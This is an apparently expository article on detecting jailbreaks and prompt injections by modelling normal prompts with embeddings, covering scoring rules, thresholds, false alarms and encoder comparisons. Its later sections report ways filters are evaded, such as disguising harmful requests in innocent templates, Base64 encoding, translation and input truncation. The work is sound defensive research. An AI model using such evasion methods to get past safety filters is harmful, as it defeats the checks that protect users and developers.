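# Modelling Normal Prompts with Embeddings: Representation, Stability and False Alarms

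## How a detector of unusual prompts works

A detector of unusual prompts is a filter that checks prompts before they reach a language model. Its builders collect prompts from ordinary users, describe the collection numerically, and flag any new prompt that lies far from it. They hope to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which are pieces of text placed in a model's input to override the instructions of its developer or user. The method is attractive because it needs no examples of either, since an attack that nobody has seen before may still look unlike normal traffic. However, the detector also flags benign prompts, meaning prompts from users who are neither attacking the system nor asking for prohibited help, when they are unusual.

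For example, customers might spend months asking a household appliance shop's support chatbot about deliveries, refunds and blinking error lights. Then one of them pastes in a paragraph of legal language, citing a warranty clause and a statutory period for repair, and asks whether the shop accepts liability. Nobody has sent the chatbot anything like it. The prompt is harmless and probably matters a good deal to the customer. But a filter that detects unusual prompts only measures how far the new prompt lies from the old ones, and blocks it if that distance is above a limit. Whether the customer gets an answer depends on how the builders compute the distance and where they set the limit.

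### Encoder, reference set, threshold

The encoder is the model that turns a text into an embedding: a vector of fixed length, computed so that texts similar in meaning lie close together. BGE-M3, a widely used multilingual encoder, outputs 1,024 numbers for a three-word question and 1,024 for a page of contract law. Language models first produce one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and a pooling step then merges these into one, for instance by averaging. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, a benchmark for finding anomalous texts, write the whole detector as

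$$f(s) = h(\mathrm{Pooling}(M(s))),$$

where $s$ is the text, $M$ the encoder and $h$ a rule that returns 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, $\cos(x,y) = x \cdot y / (\|x\|\|y\|)$, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many detectors first scale every embedding to length 1. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance and cosine similarity can then be calculated from each other, because $\|x-y\|^2 = 2(1-\cos(x,y))$. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity in a detector that learns only from safe text. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63 and a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1, and the nearest neighbour by one measure is also the nearest by the other.

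The detector scores a new prompt against a reference set of stored prompts, which for the shop might be six months of chat logs. Some scoring rules keep every embedding in the set, while others reduce it to an average and a few measures of spread, or to a small trained model. Some of the logged prompts may be attacks that nobody noticed, a problem that curated collections mostly avoid. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) call this contamination in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, and the more of it there is, the more it distorts the boundary around normal data.

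The threshold converts the score into a decision. Builders choose it using a calibration set, a separate batch of benign prompts that shows how high such prompts can be expected to score.

### One class or two

A detector of unusual prompts is a one-class detector. Its builders fit it only to benign examples, and it flags whatever differs from them. The obvious alternative is a binary classifier, which learns from both benign prompts and attacks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) compares several such classifiers on telling jailbreaks from other prompts. It gets its best result from BERT, a 2018 language model, when BERT both computes the features and learns to classify the prompts.

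The two designs treat the legal prompt differently. A two-class model will probably classify a paragraph about warranty law as benign, because it has little in common with known jailbreaks. A one-class detector has no attack class to compare it with, so it may flag the paragraph just for being unusual. However, the two-class model depends on the quality of its attack examples. Ruff and colleagues point out that anything not normal is by definition an anomaly, so labelled anomalies rarely represent the whole class. A classifier can separate the known ones perfectly and still be no use on new ones. They also report that even a few labelled anomalies can improve detection significantly, so they are worth using where they exist.

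A detector can also reverse the one-class design and store attacks instead of normal prompts. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) keeps a fixed list of 13,811 English attack prompts, embeds each new prompt $x$ with BGE-M3, and flags it if its highest cosine similarity to any stored attack, $s(x) = \max_{c} f(x)^\top c$, reaches a threshold. This rule lets the legal prompt through because it resembles no stored attack, but it also misses any attack that resembles none of them.

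Some detectors are hybrids that look for departures from normal prompts but use features that depend on known attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents MTK, which works on the protected model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes while processing a prompt. At every layer, MTK ranks a mixed bank of benign and malicious reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and records the rank of the nearest benign one. An anomaly detector then flags sequences of ranks that depart from the benign pattern. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran the released code with its bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious.

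A one-class score cannot distinguish between the reasons a prompt is rare. Ruff and colleagues illustrate these reasons with cats. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly because a different process produced it, a LaPerm is an outlier because it is a rare breed, and a new breed of cat is a novelty, which calls for an update of what counts as normal. The methods for finding all three are essentially the same. In these terms, a jailbreak is an anomaly, while the legal paragraph is an outlier, or a novelty if the shop has just begun selling to landlords.

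### Scoring rules and the shapes they assume

Most scoring rules depend on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. Under this assumption, normal data follow some probability density $p^+$ and mostly fall in a small, bounded region, while anomalies may lie anywhere else. An anomaly is then a point where $p^+(x)$ is at or below some small value. Nobody knows $p^+$ for customer prompts, so each rule relies on a guess about its shape.

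The crudest model assumes that the embeddings of benign prompts form a single cloud that spreads equally in every direction. The detector averages the reference embeddings to get $\mu$ and scores a new embedding $z$ by its distance to that mean, $\|z-\mu\|$.

Real clouds are stretched. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of the data's own spread:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

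where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the tendency of pairs of coordinates to vary together. Ranking points by this score is equivalent to fitting a single multivariate Gaussian (the bell curve in many dimensions) and ranking them by how improbable it makes them. Benign prompts now form an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

A two-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose the horizontal axis of the shop's embeddings reflects which product the customer mentions and the vertical axis reflects how formal the language is. (The coordinates of real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.) Customers mention many different products but nearly all write casually, so the variance is 4 along the horizontal axis and 0.25 along the vertical, which gives standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The mean is (0, 0) and the covariance is zero. A casual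 question about an obscure spare part is at (3, 0), and the legal paragraph is at (0, 1.5).

| Prompt | Position | Euclidean distance to the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure spare part | (3, 0) | 3 | $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$ |
| Legal paragraph | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | $\sqrt{2.25/0.25} = 3$ |

The spare part is twice as odd as the legal paragraph by Euclidean distance, but Mahalanobis distance reverses that ratio because the legal paragraph departs from the norm in a direction in which customers' prompts hardly ever vary. Ganguly and colleagues show the same effect on real text, using 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic embeddings. The AUROC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.733 for Euclidean distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

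To make this correction, the builders must estimate a covariance matrix from the reference set and invert it. For 1,024 dimensions, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, and if there are fewer reference prompts than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, warn that computing the inverse can be numerically unstable even when it exists. They also applied a standard normality test to image embeddings, class by class, and it rejected the hypothesis that the embeddings are Gaussian.

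A single ellipsoid fails in a more basic way when benign traffic has several centres. If half the customers write about deliveries and half about broken machines, the mean lies between the two groups, where there may be no prompts at all, and both distance rules give this empty spot a score of zero, the most normal score possible. A Gaussian mixture model replaces the one ellipsoid with $K$ of them,

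$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$, and uses $-\log p(z)$ as the score. It assumes that benign use falls into a modest number of topics, each roughly elliptical. The builders must pick $K$, and every cluster needs its own covariance matrix, so the problem of estimation returns $K$ times over unless they simplify the matrices.

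Nearest-neighbour scoring assumes no global shape for the reference embeddings. It scores a new embedding $z$ by its distance to the $k$-th nearest reference embedding, $r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$. A large value means that the new prompt lies in a sparsely populated region. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest keeps one stray reference prompt from making its surroundings look normal. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for one image collection and $k=200$ for another, while Xiao and Fan used $k=3$ for text. To see why the choice matters, suppose the shop adds thirty legal letters to its reference set after the first complaint. With $k=3$, the next such letter has three close neighbours and passes. With $k=50$, its fiftieth neighbour is still a distant question about a refund, so its score stays high. The rule also applies the same distance limit everywhere, which makes it more likely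 to flag legitimate prompts on topics that people write about rarely or in very varied ways.

The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary without estimating a density first. A kernel function maps the embeddings implicitly into a richer space, and there the method looks for the flat surface that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin:

$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad \langle w, \phi(z_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

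Here $n$ is the number of reference prompts, $\phi$ is the mapping, $w$ and $\rho$ fix the surface, and each $\xi_i$ measures how far reference prompt $i$ falls on the wrong side. A new prompt $z$ has the score $\rho - \langle w, \phi(z)\rangle$, which is positive when $z$ lies outside. In the original space, the boundary can curve and enclose several separate regions. The most practical feature is $\nu$, which caps the share of reference prompts that can end up outside. Setting $\nu = 0.05$ therefore gives a false alarm rate of roughly 5%, as long as new benign prompts resemble the reference prompts. Ruff and colleagues point out that the method assumes anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space. Builders seldom state this assumption, and it fails when attackers imitate ordinary requests.

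Each tree in an isolation forest picks a coordinate and a cut-off at random, splits the data there, and repeats until every point is alone. Points in dense regions take many splits to isolate and outliers take few, so a short average path through the trees gives a high anomaly score. The method needs neither a covariance matrix nor a distance. It assumes that unusual prompts stand out on individual coordinates, which suits tables of measurements better than embeddings, where meaning tends to be spread over many coordinates.

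An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Trained only on benign embeddings, it learns to reconstruct those, and the score of a new embedding $z$ is the reconstruction error $\|z - d(e(z))\|^2$, where $e$ compresses and $d$ expands. (Here $e$ is separate from the encoder that produced the embedding.) The method assumes that benign data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the embedding space. In the two-dimensional example, the simplest linear version keeps the horizontal coordinate and discards the vertical one. The spare part at (3, 0) then gets an error of 0 and the legal paragraph an error of 2.25, which agrees with the Mahalanobis ranking. But a prompt at (300, 0) also gets an error of 0. The detector misses any point on the surface, however far it lies from everything in the reference set.

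No rule is best in every case, and results vary widely. Sun and colleagues took a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average across five collections of unfamiliar images, 37.94% passed under Mahalanobis distance and 29.15% under nearest-neighbour distance. Yet Mahalanobis distance was far better at catching pictures of house numbers (9.24% passed, against 27.97%) and far worse on photographs of places (83.50% against 47.84%). Ruff and colleagues tested nine methods on corrupted images of handwritten digits. A plain Gaussian model scored an AUROC of 100% when they added fog and 7.5% when they changed the size of the digit. A value so far below 50% means that the model usually rated the resized digits as more normal than the normal ones.

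For text, the choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than the choice of encoder. Xiao and Fan tested ten scoring rules with 33 kinds of embedding on news, reviews, emails, spam and similar collections. With embeddings from large language models, neural rules such as the autoencoder had no advantage over nearest neighbours or isolation forests. None of the collections consisted of jailbreaks, so the result is a reason to start with a simple rule, but it doesn't settle which rule to deploy.

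### Setting the threshold

Builders usually start from the share of benign prompts they are willing to flag, which they call $\alpha$, and work backwards. Tehabsim and colleagues give the rule in its standard form. With reference data $R$, calibration set $C$ and score $s(x;R)$, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x;R) : x \in C\}\big),$$

the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the calibration scores, and the detector flags a prompt when $s(x;R) > \tau_\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ this is the score that 95% of calibration prompts do not exceed.

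The choice of $\alpha$ determines whether the detector blocks the shop's legal paragraph. If benign prompts in the two-dimensional example follow the Gaussian, the share of them with a Mahalanobis distance above $t$ is $e^{-t^2/2}$. About 32% of benign prompts are therefore more unusual than the spare-part prompt at distance 1.5, and about 1.1% are more unusual than the legal paragraph at distance 3. A limit of 5% sets the threshold at 2.45, so the detector blocks the legal paragraph. A limit of 1% sets it at 3.03, and the paragraph narrowly passes. With Euclidean distance and a 5% limit, the threshold would be close to 4 and both prompts would pass.

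Real embeddings follow no such formula, so builders estimate the quantile from data, and they need plenty of it. In one of their calibration settings, Tehabsim and colleagues use 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. With 200 scores and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is the 198th lowest score, with two above it. A new benign prompt from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 places in the order, and three of these lie above the threshold, so the expected false alarm rate is 3/201, or about 1.5%. Using the 199th score instead lowers the rate to 1.0%. Even then, one unusual prompt among the 200 can shift the threshold noticeably.

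The calibration prompts must also stay out of the reference set. A prompt in both sets is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so its score is too low. This lowers the threshold, and new users then trigger more alarms than planned. Tehabsim and colleagues explain that changing the calibration set moves only the threshold, whereas changing the reference set alters the scores and therefore the threshold too. The quantile gives the planned false alarm rate only for prompts that resemble the calibration set. The same study finds that thresholds set on curated prompts frequently exceed their false alarm limits on real traffic.

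### Measuring the errors

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Because attacks are rare, even a small FPR can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them attacks, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 90 attacks and 999 benign prompts, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. At an FPR of 5%, fewer than one in fifty is real. How bad this is depends on what follows an alarm. Ruff and colleagues contrast a bank whose analysts can investigate a fixed number of alerts a day with a card company that freezes the card automatically. The bank wants as many true cases as possible among its top-scoring alerts, while the card company has to cap false alarms because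 each one angers a customer. A chatbot that refuses flagged prompts outright is like the card company, while one that passes them to a human agent is more like the bank. Passing them to a human agent would be the sensible arrangement for the legal paragraph.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. For prompts, it is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can badly mislead anyone about to deploy one. Suppose every attack scores higher than 95% of benign prompts and lower than the remaining 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, but at an FPR of 1% the detector catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a stated low FPR, separately for each family of attacks, with AUROC alongside as a measure of ranking.

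FPR@95 is the false-positive rate, or the share of harmless prompts flagged, at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts. In the example just given, it is 5%. Sun and colleagues use nearly the same name, FPR95, for a different measure. They count familiar inputs as the positive class, so their figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. A low value is good in both cases, but figures from the two conventions cannot be compared.

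### Where the idea comes from

Computer security used this design long before chatbots. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed a general model of intrusion detection that kept a statistical profile of each user's past behaviour, compared every new audit record with it, updated it as needed, and reported anomalies. The model did not depend on the type of machine, the vulnerability or the kind of intrusion, and the case for one-class prompt filters rests on the same independence. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji profiled programs instead of users. They found that short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, distinguished well between normal and abnormal runs of several common UNIX programs. They collected normal behaviour both by deliberately exercising as many of a program's functions as possible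 and by tracing it in live use. The reference set for a prompt detector can likewise come from a curated collection of instructions or from logs of what users typed.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem out of concern that an image classifier would confidently label a picture of something absent from its training data, rather than to catch intruders. They call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the reference set. Xiao and Fan review later methods for text, including one from 2019 that learns several "context vectors" from normal sentences and scores a new text by its average cosine distance to them, and one from 2021 that trains a language model on the raw text. Benchmarks since 2024 have mostly applied a standard scoring rule to ready-made embeddings from large language models. Ganguly and colleagues apply the OOD approach to harmful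 prompts, using three off-the-shelf encoders together.

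## Which embedding models represent prompts and what they record

Builders of prompt detectors rarely train their own encoder. They download one or pay to use one through an API. Developers made nearly all of these encoders for search, to find passages that answer a question, so a detector inherits a measure of similarity suited to that task. No scoring rule can distinguish two texts if the encoder gives them almost the same embedding. If the encoder separates texts strongly by language or subject, the detector's distances will mostly reflect those differences.

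### The encoders in use

| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | Input limit in tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 256 | English |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 384 | 512 | English |
| BGE-M3 | 1,024 | 8,192 | over 100 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 1,024 | 512 | about 100 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m-long | 768 | 8,192 | English |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 8,192 | many |
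| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 8,192 | many |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | about 32,000 | over 100 |

The two BGE models come from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, E5 from Microsoft and Qwen3-Embedding from Alibaba. Builders can run all of these models on their own hardware except OpenAI's, which they can use only by sending every prompt to OpenAI.

The small BGE model has 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the Qwen model has about 8 billion. Small encoders are attractive because a filter delays every prompt, and smaller models run faster. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a filter on the small BGE model and timed it on a modest graphics card. Embedding a prompt took 35.27 milliseconds, and the fastest of their seven classifiers took another 2.32 milliseconds to score it. They quote 255 milliseconds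 for Llama Guard 2, a language model that judges prompts directly.

### Training on pairs, then pooling

Developers train such encoders on pairs of related texts, for example a question and its answer, or a title and its article. In each step they embed a batch of pairs and adjust the network so that every text has a higher cosine with its partner than with the other texts in the batch. For a question $q$ with partner $p^+$, the usual quantity to minimise is

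$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\cos(q,\,p_j)/t}},$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_m$ are the candidate texts in the batch, including the partner, and $t$ is a small number called the temperature. Suppose $t = 0.1$ and a question about a blocked drain has a cosine of 0.8 with its answer and 0.3 and 0.1 with two unrelated texts. The loss is then 0.008, and the network hardly changes. If one of the wrong texts had a cosine of 0.7 instead, the loss would be 0.31. The training therefore pushes hardest on near misses.

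This formula does not include the asker's intent. The question "How do I open this lock without the key?" is paired with a passage about opening locks, whether the person typing is a locksmith, a burglar or a locked-out tenant. The choice of pairs does affect which texts the encoder places close together, though. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) point out in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that one encoder may put similar texts close together while another puts questions close to their answers.

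Developers can also turn a language model into an encoder by training it further. Xiao and Fan tested three versions of the same models: one trained to fill in hidden words, one then given contrastive training (the kind just described) without labelled pairs, and one trained on labelled pairs. With LLaMA-3 and an average over tokens, the AUROC for telling negative sentences about films from positive ones was 58.5% for the first version, 60.6% for the second and 69.6% for the third. Versions trained on labelled pairs also ranked best across the benchmark.

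Besides a plain average, pooling can use a weighted mean that gives later tokens more influence, or keep only the vector of a special marker, which BERT places at the start of the text and most large language models place at the end. Xiao and Fan found the end marker better than either mean in most cases, but the exceptions were large. On emails, one Mistral model scored 89.5% with the end marker and 76.0% with the mean. On one set of encyclopedia entries, a LLaMA-3 model scored 75.4% with the end marker and 94.8% with the mean. Builders should treat pooling as part of the encoder and test it on their own data.

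### Hidden states of the protected model

A detector can do without a separate encoder by using hidden states, which the protected model computes anyway. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, represent a prompt $p$ of $T$ tokens by

$$r = h_T^L(p),$$

the hidden state of the last token in the last of $L$ layers. Each token's vector can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last one reflects the whole prompt. The method adds little computing time and has no input limit beyond the model's own. But the builders need access to the inside of the model, which most commercial services don't give.

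Hidden states also differ from encoder outputs in purpose. An encoder should give related texts similar outputs, whereas a language model uses its final hidden state to choose the next word. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) argue in *EEG-Defender* that this makes the late layers a poor place to look for jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak gets the model to begin a helpful answer, just as a harmless question would. They plotted 60 ordinary prompts, 60 openly harmful ones and 60 jailbreaks made with automatic methods. The jailbreaks lay near the harmful prompts in the sixth layer but had moved towards the ordinary ones by layers 28 and 32.

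They then trained a separate classifier for each of 32 layers, using user prompts from a public chatbot demonstration. The harmful examples were prompts that the model had refused, and they tested whether the classifiers could recognise jailbreaks that it had failed to refuse. Accuracy stayed above 80% up to the twelfth layer and was lower in later layers. Their defence computes the average embedding of benign prompts and of refused prompts at each layer. Each early layer classifies a new prompt by the nearer average, and the defence refuses the prompt if enough layers classify it as harmful. They report that it cut successful jailbreaks by about 85%, compared with about 50% for the best earlier defences. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics also follows a prompt through the layers.

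Wang and colleagues found that classifiers trained on final-layer states fail outside their training data. Using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained two-class support vector machines to separate Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, from one of two collections of harmful questions. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, the best classifier caught 43.4% and many caught almost nothing. One Llama-3.1-70B classifier scored 99.4% on familiar data but caught only 0.5% and 0.4% of the requests in the two unfamiliar collections. The classifiers also flagged between 4.8% and 20.8% of harmless instructions from Dolly, and larger models did no better.

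### Comparisons of encoders

Xiao and Fan's benchmark is the broadest comparison, but it does not cover prompts. On each of its 12 datasets, the detectors train only on normal texts. The Reuters news dataset has 4,435 training texts and 4,723 test texts, and the IMDB film review dataset has 10,000 and 40,000. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over ten scoring rules, for the weakest and strongest of the 33 embeddings.

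| Dataset | Normal texts | Anomalies | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (one of five versions) | Encyclopedia entries of one class | Entries of four other classes | 72.3 | 98.2 |
| Reuters | News of earnings and acquisitions | Other news | 60.1 | 92.5 |
| SMS | Ordinary text messages | Spam | 40.3 | 91.4 |
| Enron | Emails from two accounts | Emails from accounts with one message each | 57.7 | 89.5 |
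| 20Newsgroups | Posts from 19 discussion groups | For-sale notices | 46.6 | 72.0 |
| Web of Science | Psychology abstracts | Abstracts from six other fields | 39.7 | 67.2 |
| IMDB | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 43.7 | 56.5 |

A change of subject is often easy to detect, as DBpedia and Reuters show, but for-sale notices and psychology abstracts are harder. The for-sale notices probably resemble normal posts because people sell the same computers and cars that other groups discuss. The psychology abstracts share an academic style with the other abstracts and some subject matter with the medical ones. On film reviews, where only the reviewer's verdict changes, even the strongest embedding does little better than guessing.

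Some combinations of embedding and scoring rule did better than the averages over scoring rules suggest. Nearest-neighbour scoring with its best embedding reached 73.4% on IMDB and 80.9% on Web of Science. No encoder was best on every dataset. OpenAI's large model scored 92.1% on Reuters but only 65.4% on spam, where a LLaMA-2 encoder reached 91.4%. Xiao and Fan's tables of results, with embeddings as rows and scoring rules as columns, are so regular that they could hide half the entries and estimate them with average errors of 2.5% to 7%. A builder could therefore test half the combinations and estimate the rest, but would still need examples of the anomalies that matter.

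Studies of prompts have mostly used supervised classifiers on top of embeddings. An early example, *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024), used 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, and held out a fifth for testing. It compared OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with two open encoders, gte-large and all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear gap between malicious and benign prompts. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.764 with OpenAI's embeddings, 0.731 with gte-large and 0.730 with MiniLM. Ayub and Majumdar suggest that OpenAI's encoder may have done better because its vectors are longer, but gte-large scored almost the same as MiniLM even though it outputs 1,024 numbers and MiniLM only 384.

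The dataset can affect results far more than the encoder. With MiniLM and logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), Ayub and Majumdar got an AUROC of 0.608. *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) reports an AUROC of 1.000 with the same encoder and type of classifier on a dataset of 509 prompts, with no errors on the 102 test prompts. Jayathilaka attributes the perfect score to the small, controlled dataset.

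Galinkin and Sablotny's classifiers, also first presented in 2024, show that encoders can perform similarly in one test and very differently in another. They trained on 80% of a collection of 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and compared a random forest on Snowflake embeddings with one on embeddings from NVIDIA's E5-based encoder. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

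| Test data | Encoder | F1 | FPR | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own collection | Snowflake | 0.83 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Their own collection | E5-based | 0.82 | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| JailbreakHub | Snowflake | 0.96 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakHub | E5-based | 0.62 | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| ToxicChat | Snowflake | 0.28 | 0.2% | 81.3% |
| ToxicChat | E5-based | 0.33 | 4.6% | 29.7% |

The two encoders perform almost equally well on their own collection. On JailbreakHub, a set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from online forums, the E5-based detector flags over thirty times as many harmless prompts as the Snowflake-based one. Snowflake's 0.96 also warrants some caution, because JailbreakHub and most of the training data come from the same research project. On ToxicChat, which does not share that origin, the Snowflake detector missed four in five jailbreaks.

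Reflex-Guard is a more recent system of the same type. Ahmed and colleagues trained its classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts written by people testing AI systems and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. They tested the classifiers on another 2,000 AlpacaEval prompts and 2,568 harmful prompts from three other collections. At the default threshold, a 0.25 predicted probability of harm, logistic regression detected 94.7% of the harmful prompts with an FPR of 5.4%. Their best classifier, which builds decision trees one after another, detected 95.9% with a precision of 95.2%.

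These figures conflict with another result in the study. A precision of 95.2% on that test set means that about 124 harmless prompts scored above 0.25, but Ahmed and colleagues also report that the highest score among the 2,000 harmless prompts was 0.027, which would mean no false alarms. The mix of languages is also a problem. The harmful test prompts include 800 in Bengali and the harmless ones include none, so a classifier that only reacted to Bengali would appear to detect harm.

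*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* uses no classifier and instead measures a prompt's similarity to a stored list of English attacks. It tested BGE-M3, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3 on four collections, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Two of the collections consist mainly of standard prompt injections and jailbreak templates. On one of these, BGE-M3 caught between 78.5% and 91.9% of attacks, depending on language and translation, with the FPR limited to 1%. On a varied collection of unsafe requests from NVIDIA, it caught between 3.3% and 6.4%. The other two encoders did about as badly on these requests, which didn't resemble the stored attacks.

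Encoders with similar AUROCs again differed when the FPR was limited to 1%. On Chinese translations from the collection that also supplied the stored attacks, BGE-M3 had an AUROC of 0.781 and E5 had 0.733, but at that limit BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of attacks and E5 caught 4.8%.

The study's most impressive result is a 96.2% average reduction in successful jailbreaks on this collection, but the filter can't have achieved this at the 1% limit. In the Russian test with one target model, five attacks succeeded after filtering, which the study gives as 62.5% of the unsafe prompts that got through. That means only eight of 500 got through, so the filter must have blocked 98.4% of them, compared with about 22% at the 1% limit. The threshold in the jailbreak test must have been much looser, which would have blocked more harmless prompts too.

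### Intent, subject and wording

Ahmed and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that BGE embeddings capture the intent of a prompt. Their classifiers passed most of the harmless prompts, which included questions about historical violence, medicine and law. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that classifiers using hidden states respond more to phrasing than to intent. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful requests while keeping the grammar and length the same, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Classifiers trained to separate the original requests from everyday instructions still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions into different sentence patterns, the classifiers accepted 83% to 100% of them.

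Individual words had a similar effect. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of them. Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same data. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Since word counts are enough to tell such collections apart, high accuracy on them is weak evidence that a representation records a prompt's intent.

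The vectors may still encode intent. The classifier learned phrasing because that separated its training sets most easily. With better-matched examples, it might find a direction in which harmful and harmless requests differ. A one-class detector has no harmful examples, so it can't search for such a direction, and its distance combines the differences in all directions. Suppose a typical harmless prompt lies 0.9 from its neighbours because of subject and wording, and harmful intent shifts a prompt by 0.3 at right angles to that. The distance becomes $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.95$, an increase of about 5%, which ordinary variation between customers would easily hide.

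Attackers can exploit this weakness by making a harmful request look harmless. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 harmful requests that an automatic method had broken up and placed inside innocent-looking templates. At the default threshold, their filter caught none of them, although it caught all 60 harmful requests that ended in meaningless characters. They recommend lowering the threshold to 0.03 when a prompt mentions research or education, and report that this catches all 60 of the disguised requests. But they also report that most of these requests scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is too low to be caught at 0.03. A lower threshold for prompts that mention education would also mostly affect students and teachers.

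Negation is hard for a related reason. "Explain how to disable the child lock" and "Explain how to stop my child disabling the lock" share their subject and most of their words but have opposite aims. A search engine could reasonably return the same manual page for both, so training an encoder for search is unlikely to teach it to separate them. In the film reviews, telling praise from criticism often depends on a "not" or a "hardly", and the average AUROC stayed between 43.7% and 56.5%. This is only weak, indirect evidence, because a review can be negative without containing a negation.

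The embedding of an encoded prompt may carry no trace of the request. When Ahmed and colleagues gave their filter 100 harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters and digits, it caught 7. It caught all 100 after they added a step that decodes such text first, but this step doesn't help with encodings it doesn't recognise. The step also needs care with benign prompts, because the test for Base64, as they describe it, looks for any four characters from the permitted set, and the word "shop" would qualify.

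Even multilingual encoders produce embeddings that clearly reflect a prompt's language. In the codebook study, holding the FPR near 1% on one collection required a cosine threshold of 0.79 for English prompts but 0.73 or 0.74 for machine-translated Arabic. The stored attacks are in English, so translated prompts lie further from them. In a separate test, apparently with one shared threshold, the full list flagged 80.1% of harmless English prompts and 29.0% of their Arabic counterparts. The effect would reverse for a one-class detector with an English reference set, because a customer's Arabic prompts would lie further from normal and be more likely to cause false alarms.

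Prompt length also affects the embedding. Ahmed and colleagues argue that scaling every embedding to length 1 makes decisions depend less on prompt length. But scaling doesn't change an embedding's direction, and a long prompt's embedding can still point in a different direction from that of a short prompt on the same subject.

Encoding software commonly cuts prompts that exceed the model's input limit, without warning. The small BGE model accepts 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. If a customer pastes in two pages of warranty terms and types a question underneath, the question has no effect on the embedding. Any two prompts with the same first 512 tokens get identical embeddings.

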